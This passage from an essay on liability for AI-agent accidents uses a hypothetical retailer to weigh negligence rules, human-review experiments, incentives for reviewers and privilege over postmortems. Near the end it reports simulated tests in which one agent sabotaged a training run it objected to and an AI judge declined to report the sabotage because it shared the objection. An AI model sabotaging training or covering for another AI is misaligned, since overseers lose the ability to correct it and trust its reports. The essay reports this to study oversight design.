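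A good objection is that the vendor and the retailer can bargain. Under the cap, the safeguard would save the retailer $16,200 a year, so the retailer could offer $12,000 for it and both would gain. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell accepts a version of this argument. If customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for risky products, which gives the maker enough reason to be careful without liability. But the retailer can't easily tell whether a safeguard would cut its risk from 8% to 5%, and outsiders such as the café owner have no part in the bargain.

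### How negligence can give both a reason

A negligence rule avoids the problem of fixed shares, because who pays depends on who was careless. Suppose a court expects the vendor to build the safeguard. If the vendor hasn't built it, the vendor pays for the whole loss, and otherwise the retailer bears it.

If the retailer is reviewing changes, a vendor without the safeguard faces an expected liability of 8% of $600,000, or $48,000. The safeguard costs $10,000 and removes that liability, so the vendor builds it. The retailer then knows that it will bear any loss that still happens. Reviewing changes costs it $30,000 but cuts the chance of a loss from 14% to 5%, which lowers its expected loss by $54,000, so it reviews. Each company faces the full loss when it decides, even though only one of them would pay. Neither would gain by changing its decision, and the total expected cost is $70,000,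 the lowest available.

*Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018) objects that negligence liability gives both parties efficient incentives only under "unrealistically ideal conditions". AI agents make several of these conditions harder to meet.

Courts have to be able to tell how much care a party took. In Shavell's example, a court may be able to establish how fast a driver was going, but not how often the driver looked in the mirror. Similarly, a log can record that a developer approved a migration at 14:08, but not whether the developer understood it. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has good reason to spend money on getting approvals, but little reason to spend it on making sure developers understand what they approve.

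Courts can also misjudge how much care was enough. According to Shavell, companies may therefore take excessive care to reduce the risk of being wrongly found negligent. The retailer, for example, might require four signatures on a change that needs one.

The party at fault must also be able to pay. If the vendor is a start-up with $100,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected liability falls to $8,000 and it would be cheaper to skip the safeguard and risk bankruptcy. A contractual cap has the same effect on a rich vendor. Under a $60,000 cap that applies even to negligence, a careless vendor's expected liability is only $4,800 a year. The support engineer is an extreme case, since the threat of having to pay $540,000 deters her no more than the threat of losing everything she owns. Shavell lists minimum assets and safety regulation among the possible remedies.

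Even a perfect court would usually judge how carefully a company ran its agent, not how often. A retailer that properly reviewed every change would owe outsiders nothing for the accidents that still happened, so it would have no reason to consider their losses before running the agent twice as often.

Economists have begun to adapt the model to AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) considers an expert who can pay to verify an AI system's advice. Making the expert liable for harm gives them the right incentive to verify. Making the developer liable weakens that incentive but gives the developer more reason to make the system accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is better only where it leads to critical supervision. Once the technology is accurate enough, they would make the developer liable and do without the supervision.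 Their model also predicts a stage in between, when an improvement in the AI leads people to stop supervising it although they still should.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) finds that the user should bear all the liability unless users overestimate the AI's accuracy. In that case, shifting some liability to the manufacturer can help, and may even lead users to put more effort into their own judgement. Both models are about advice that a person can reject, so they apply better to a developer who reviews a migration than to the support engineer, who never saw it.

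### Do people check more when they must answer for it?

A company relies on its employees to take care, so the model also depends on whether people pay more attention when they face consequences for mistakes. The early evidence comes from flight simulators.

Skitka's *Automation* describes a NASA-funded experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events out of 100. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who relied on the instruments alone missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, despite knowing that the instruments were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, so it was worth having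 even though it made them much worse at noticing the events it missed.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), they told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those answerable for something narrower, such as how well they tracked a target, didn't improve in the same way. A retailer that judges its reviewers by how fast they clear the queue should therefore expect faster reviews, but not more accurate ones.

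In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more, but that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, threatening an experienced developer may help the retailer less than the student results suggest.

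Recent experiments have mostly used money. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a formula for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer without working on the problem:

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose that checking a migration costs a developer $50 worth of effort, that a correct decision earns them $500, and that a wrong one costs them $500. Dividing the $50 by the $1,000 difference between those outcomes gives five percentage points, so the developer accepts the AI's answer even if their own judgement would be up to five points more accurate. If the penalty rises to $4,500, the gap shrinks to one point. The best argument for personal liability is that heavier penalties make checking more worthwhile, although they never quite eliminate the gap.

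Holstein and colleagues tested rewards rather than penalties. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept an AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had answered independently. The third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p if they had answered independently on an image where the AI was unsure.

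| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one improved accuracy, and mainly where people had something to add. With the flat bonus, many participants chose to answer for themselves and then gave the answer the AI had already shown them. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted to copying the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus also made the work more tiring, and people finished fewer images.

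Other incentives have had less effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, perhaps because it was worth only about 7p to the average participant. Participants may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, since they caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Neither a bonus nor the threat of liability can help reviewers who don't know what to look for, such as a support engineer who has to approve a migration script.

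Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the right figure themselves. If the retailer makes a developer write a justification for every rejection but not for an approval, it should expect more approvals.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers varied whether people saw AI advice and whether accuracy had stakes. Advice made people about 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, and stakes made no detectable difference to that effect. Advice also lowered accuracy, but by less when there were stakes (about 11 points, compared with about 17 without them).

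*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports similarly mixed results. A bonus didn't raise raters' overall accuracy but seemed to help on harder examples, though that improvement was only just statistically significant.

Colleagues might influence oversight more than money does. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people learning to program felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions when they worked with a partner, and they used less AI-written code. That doesn't mean they caught more of the AI's mistakes. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow wrong instructions.

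No one in these experiments risked being sued or losing a job, so they test liability only indirectly. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), comes closer by assigning people different levels of accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors. It is due to finish in December 2027.

### Why better agents are harder to watch

A reviewer who almost never finds an error has little reason to keep looking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident. That is often sensible, but it makes them less likely to notice when the AI is confident and wrong.

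Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to get a worker to check an AI's output rises without limit as the AI improves. Suppose that checking a task costs the worker $1 worth of effort and catches any error. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the worker has to earn at least $20 for each correct result before checking is worthwhile, because checking changes the result only one time in 20. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, the worker has to earn at least $1,000. Better-designed payment rules slow this growth but don't stop it.

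The proof assumes that a company can't charge its workers for mistakes. Penalties would cost the company less, but they too would have to grow as errors became rarer, until no employee could pay them.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for workers to catch. If the company plants a known error in 5% of tasks and pays $20 for each one the worker catches, checking earns an average of $1 per task, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to spot the tests. The retailer could occasionally put a bad migration in the review queue, after making sure that approving it would have no effect. It would also learn how many bad migrations its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from a record of approvals.

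### Checking, signing off and refusing

Liability can lead to several kinds of behaviour that all count as "human oversight" on paper. In real checking, a person who understands the change has time to read it and sometimes rejects it. Someone who only signs off leaves the same record without reading the change. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls oversight "procedural theater" when it is too thin to work as a safeguard.

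The $30,000 review is worth doing only if it cuts the retailer's yearly chance of a loss by at least five percentage points. If reviewers sign off so readily that the chance falls only from 20% to 18%, the review saves $12,000, and the retailer is worse off than with no review. The retailer may also give the agent more access because it believes somebody is checking.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model, suggests that rewarding visible verification would reduce harmful delegation, though not equally for all workers. The flat bonus in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues suggests that such rewards can go wrong, because people may produce whatever evidence of verification the company can see.

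Defensive refusal is the opposite failure. A developer who is punished only for bad approvals has good reason to reject anything unfamiliar, as does a central AI team that gets only the blame. The policy looks successful because no accident happens, but customers wait longer for refunds. A company can detect this failure only if it also counts the harm done by delays.

People can also protect themselves by producing more paperwork. The best evidence that liability encourages unnecessary precautions comes from medicine. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease. In states that had limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care that did more to protect them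 from lawsuits than to help their patients.

Liability may lead people who oversee AI to protect themselves by agreeing with it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) cite American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. A doctor who knows this has a legal reason to accept advice they doubt. The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, warns that people who oversee AI may be blamed whichever choice they make, and calls such a person a "liability sponge".

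Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because a human will supposedly correct it, then blame the human for failing to do so.

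Some evidence supports him. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Legal duties may also fail to address the causes of poor oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware that they may rely too much on AI, although deployers control many of the causes of this overreliance.

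Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that people can actually oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a say before the agency used it. This process would be too slow for a retailer to repeat for every agent. If we read Green as saying that oversight never works, he also goes too far, since accountability helped Skitka's students and the targeted bonus helped Holstein's participants. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, and the retailer could meet it with little effort by planting bad migrations to see whether reviewers catch them before it counts their review as a safeguard.

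### Putting the controls in place first

Even when liability motivates a company, it doesn't deter the agent, so knowing who would pay for a bad migration doesn't stop the agent from running it. DeBardeleben argues that liability therefore has to take the form of controls applied before the agent acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

Some of DeBardeleben's controls, such as independent approval, are already in the retailer's responsibility chart. Another requires the system to refuse to act when its authorisation is unclear, which would have suited the refund bug. He concedes that such controls are mostly ordinary reliability engineering. He gives another example of two AI systems sharing a weakness. In simulated tests at Anthropic, one agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

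A control that blocks unapproved migrations doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it may remain effective longer than a review as agents improve. But somebody has to pay for it. The retailer could charge expected losses to the department that benefits from the agent, much as an insurer charges a premium. The charge to the head of support operations' budget would be $120,000 a year with no controls and $48,000 with the review. She would have a reason to ask for the review, and for a cheaper safeguard from the vendor, without anyone threatening to punish her. The figures would be rough guesses at first, but she would see the cost of the risk when she chose the agent's permissions rather than after an accident.

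### The conflict with candour

Those figures could also hurt the retailer in court. Under a test associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses for this test. If the retailer had written down that a $30,000 review would save $72,000 and then not paid for the review, the document would be close to an admission of negligence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to do the calculation.

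The postmortem would help a claimant even more. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other unless they are privileged. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

A good postmortem is hard to protect this way, because the company would have written it even without the threat of a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work and had shared the report with about 50 employees. In the English case *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railway worker killed in a collision won access to the internal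 accident report because the railway had written it as much for safety as for litigation. English law protects such a report only if litigation was its dominant purpose.

A company can run two investigations, one for its engineers and one for its lawyers. After a data breach at Target, a Minnesota court largely protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure. But two investigations cost more, and the company may still have to disclose the engineers' one, so lawyers have a reason to limit what it records. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, not to recommend improvements, or to limit who saw their conclusions. Under such restrictions, the retailer's database team might never learn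 why its restore took so long.

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence gives companies some protection when they fix a problem after an accident. A claimant can't use the fix to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. The retailer can therefore take away the agent's write access without giving the photograph customer evidence of fault.

But the rule only limits what a jury hears, so it doesn't stop the other side's lawyers from reading the retailer's postmortem. Many courts also apply it only to the repair and not to the investigation that led to it, so it would cover most of the actions in the postmortem but not the list of contributing conditions. The rule also allows evidence of repairs to prove who controlled something if the parties dispute that, as they probably would in a case about an agent that nobody clearly owned.

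Protected reporting schemes take a more direct approach, and existing ones protect different things:

| American scheme | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's confidential aviation reports | The reporter's name and, usually, freedom from a penalty | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| National Transportation Safety Board investigations | The board's report, which parties can't use in a damages claim | Investigators' factual findings |
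| Patient safety organisations, under a 2005 law | Analyses of errors that hospitals send them | Medical records and other original documents |

NASA's scheme has attracted many reports, but it is designed for individuals who fear their regulator. The retailer's problem is closer to a hospital's, because the organisation that can best explain the accident is also the one that people will sue. A law like the one for hospitals could protect the retailer's analysis if the retailer sent its postmortem to an approved body, which could then warn other companies about the same agent. Claimants would still get the logs, the permissions and the names of those who approved them. Lawyers would argue over which records were protected, as they have in medicine, where American courts have disagreed about whether protection covers reports that state law already requires hospitals to keep.

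Such a law would make people inside the company more honest, but it would also make negligence harder for courts to judge, because the postmortem is often the clearest evidence of how much care the company took. Strict liability would ease this conflict, since a court would need to establish only the harm and its cause, and the retailer would lose less by admitting its mistakes. The retailer and its vendor would still have reasons to be guarded with each other, because each could use the other's admissions in a dispute over who repays whom.
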